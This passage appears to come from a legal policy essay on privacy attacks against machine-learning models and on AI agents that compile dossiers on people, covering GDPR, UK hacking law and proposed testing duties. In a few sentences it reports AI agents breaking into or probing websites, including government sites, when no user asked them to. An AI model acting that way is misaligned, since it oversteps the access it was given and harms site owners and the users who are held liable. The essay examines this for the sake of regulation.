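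NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, last updated in March 2025, gives companies and regulators shared names for attacks such as membership inference and data reconstruction, though it isn't law. The EDPB's opinion cites the 2024 edition and several of the studies above, including those by Carlini, Fredrikson, Nasr and Shokri and their colleagues. A contract or regulation that requires tests against named attacks could use NIST's definitions, which would avoid disputes like the one over what "model inversion" means.

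### People who use agents to profile others

Compiling a dossier on someone is a use of personal data under the GDPR, even if every fact in it is public. The regulation exempts purely personal or household activities, but the Court of Justice reads that exemption narrowly. In 2003 it refused to apply it to a Swedish woman who had put details about fellow church volunteers on a web page. A person who looks up an ex-partner and keeps the results to themselves might be exempt, but an employer, a landlord or anyone who publishes the dossier wouldn't be.

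Those people need a legal basis, must normally tell the subject within a month, and must keep the information accurate. Accuracy is hard to ensure with an agent whose dossiers nearly all contain at least one error. Anyone using data about health, religion or sex life needs a further exception, and in 2022 the court extended that protection to details from which someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation. An agent that works out an affair from dates in public posts could therefore create sensitive data that nobody had published.

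Because of the household exemption, data-protection law does not cover a stalker acting alone, who may be the person a victim fears most. The victim has to rely on laws against stalking, harassment or blackmail, which usually apply only once the stalker has started to act on the information. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 also makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly re-identify people in data that an organisation has de-identified, without that organisation's consent. Researchers who do so to test the de-identification have a defence if they meet certain conditions, including reporting it promptly.

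If an agent breaks into a website without its user asking, the user's criminal liability depends largely on what they knew. Britain's main hacking offence requires a person to intend to get access and to know that it is unauthorised. Someone who asked only for a neighbour's school records might therefore escape conviction, but perhaps not if they watched the agent try passwords and let it continue. In the US, the Fair Credit Reporting Act imposes duties on companies that assemble reports for decisions about jobs or credit, which could include an agent-based service that sells dossiers to employers.

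### Should the law require more?

Governments could require developers to attack their own models before release. Developers are best placed to do this because they know which records were in the training data and which occur most often. Jebreel and colleagues' tests showed that it takes few resources on small models. This testing matters most before the release of an open-weight model.

Passing a membership test might mean little, because even published tests can be badly flawed, as Das and colleagues found. If the law accepted any test, a developer could pick one that its model would pass and use the result to reassure customers. For the largest models, a strong membership test would also require training many more models of that size. A targeted testing duty looks better than a general one. It could cover models trained on private records about health, money or children, require comparison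 with control text and with the most repeated records, and exempt developers whose training data contains no personal details.

Limits on publishing attack agents are harder to defend when the agents attack models. InferPilot's developers intended it for auditors, and the same program can attack a model or audit it. Such a program is also of limited use to a stranger without matching data or a list of known members. A ban would mostly burden researchers and small companies that need to check their own models, since Sperisen and colleagues' hacking results suggest that general agents can increasingly write such programs themselves.

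Profiling agents are different because a ready-made one needs only a name or an account to start from, and its victims never agreed to any test. The teams that built the agents described earlier chose not to release them, but the next team might. A rule could allow publication of the results but require vetting for access to the working system, with a legal defence for testers like the one in Britain. It would only delay determined builders, but it would keep ready-made agents away from people who couldn't build their own.

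Duties on companies that provide agents would reach the largest number of unskilled users. The provider sees the request and the agent's actions, and can stop a task or identify an account. OpenAI's agents also probed government websites without any user asking them to hack the sites, and a provider can notice this far more easily than the user can. However, Lermen and colleagues doubt that companies can block deanonymization. Refusals would also hinder journalists, people checking on a violent ex-partner and anyone tracing a lost relative. To spot misuse, a company would have to examine its users' requests more closely, which would reduce their privacy, and people could avoid the checks by running an open-weight model.

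Providers therefore could not meet a duty to prevent all profiling. It would be more realistic to require them to test before release how readily an agent compiles files on private individuals, as Paleka and colleagues propose. Providers could also be required to record what agents do on other people's systems and to tell the owners of those systems quickly when something goes wrong. The Australian government didn't hear about the June Medicare breach until September.
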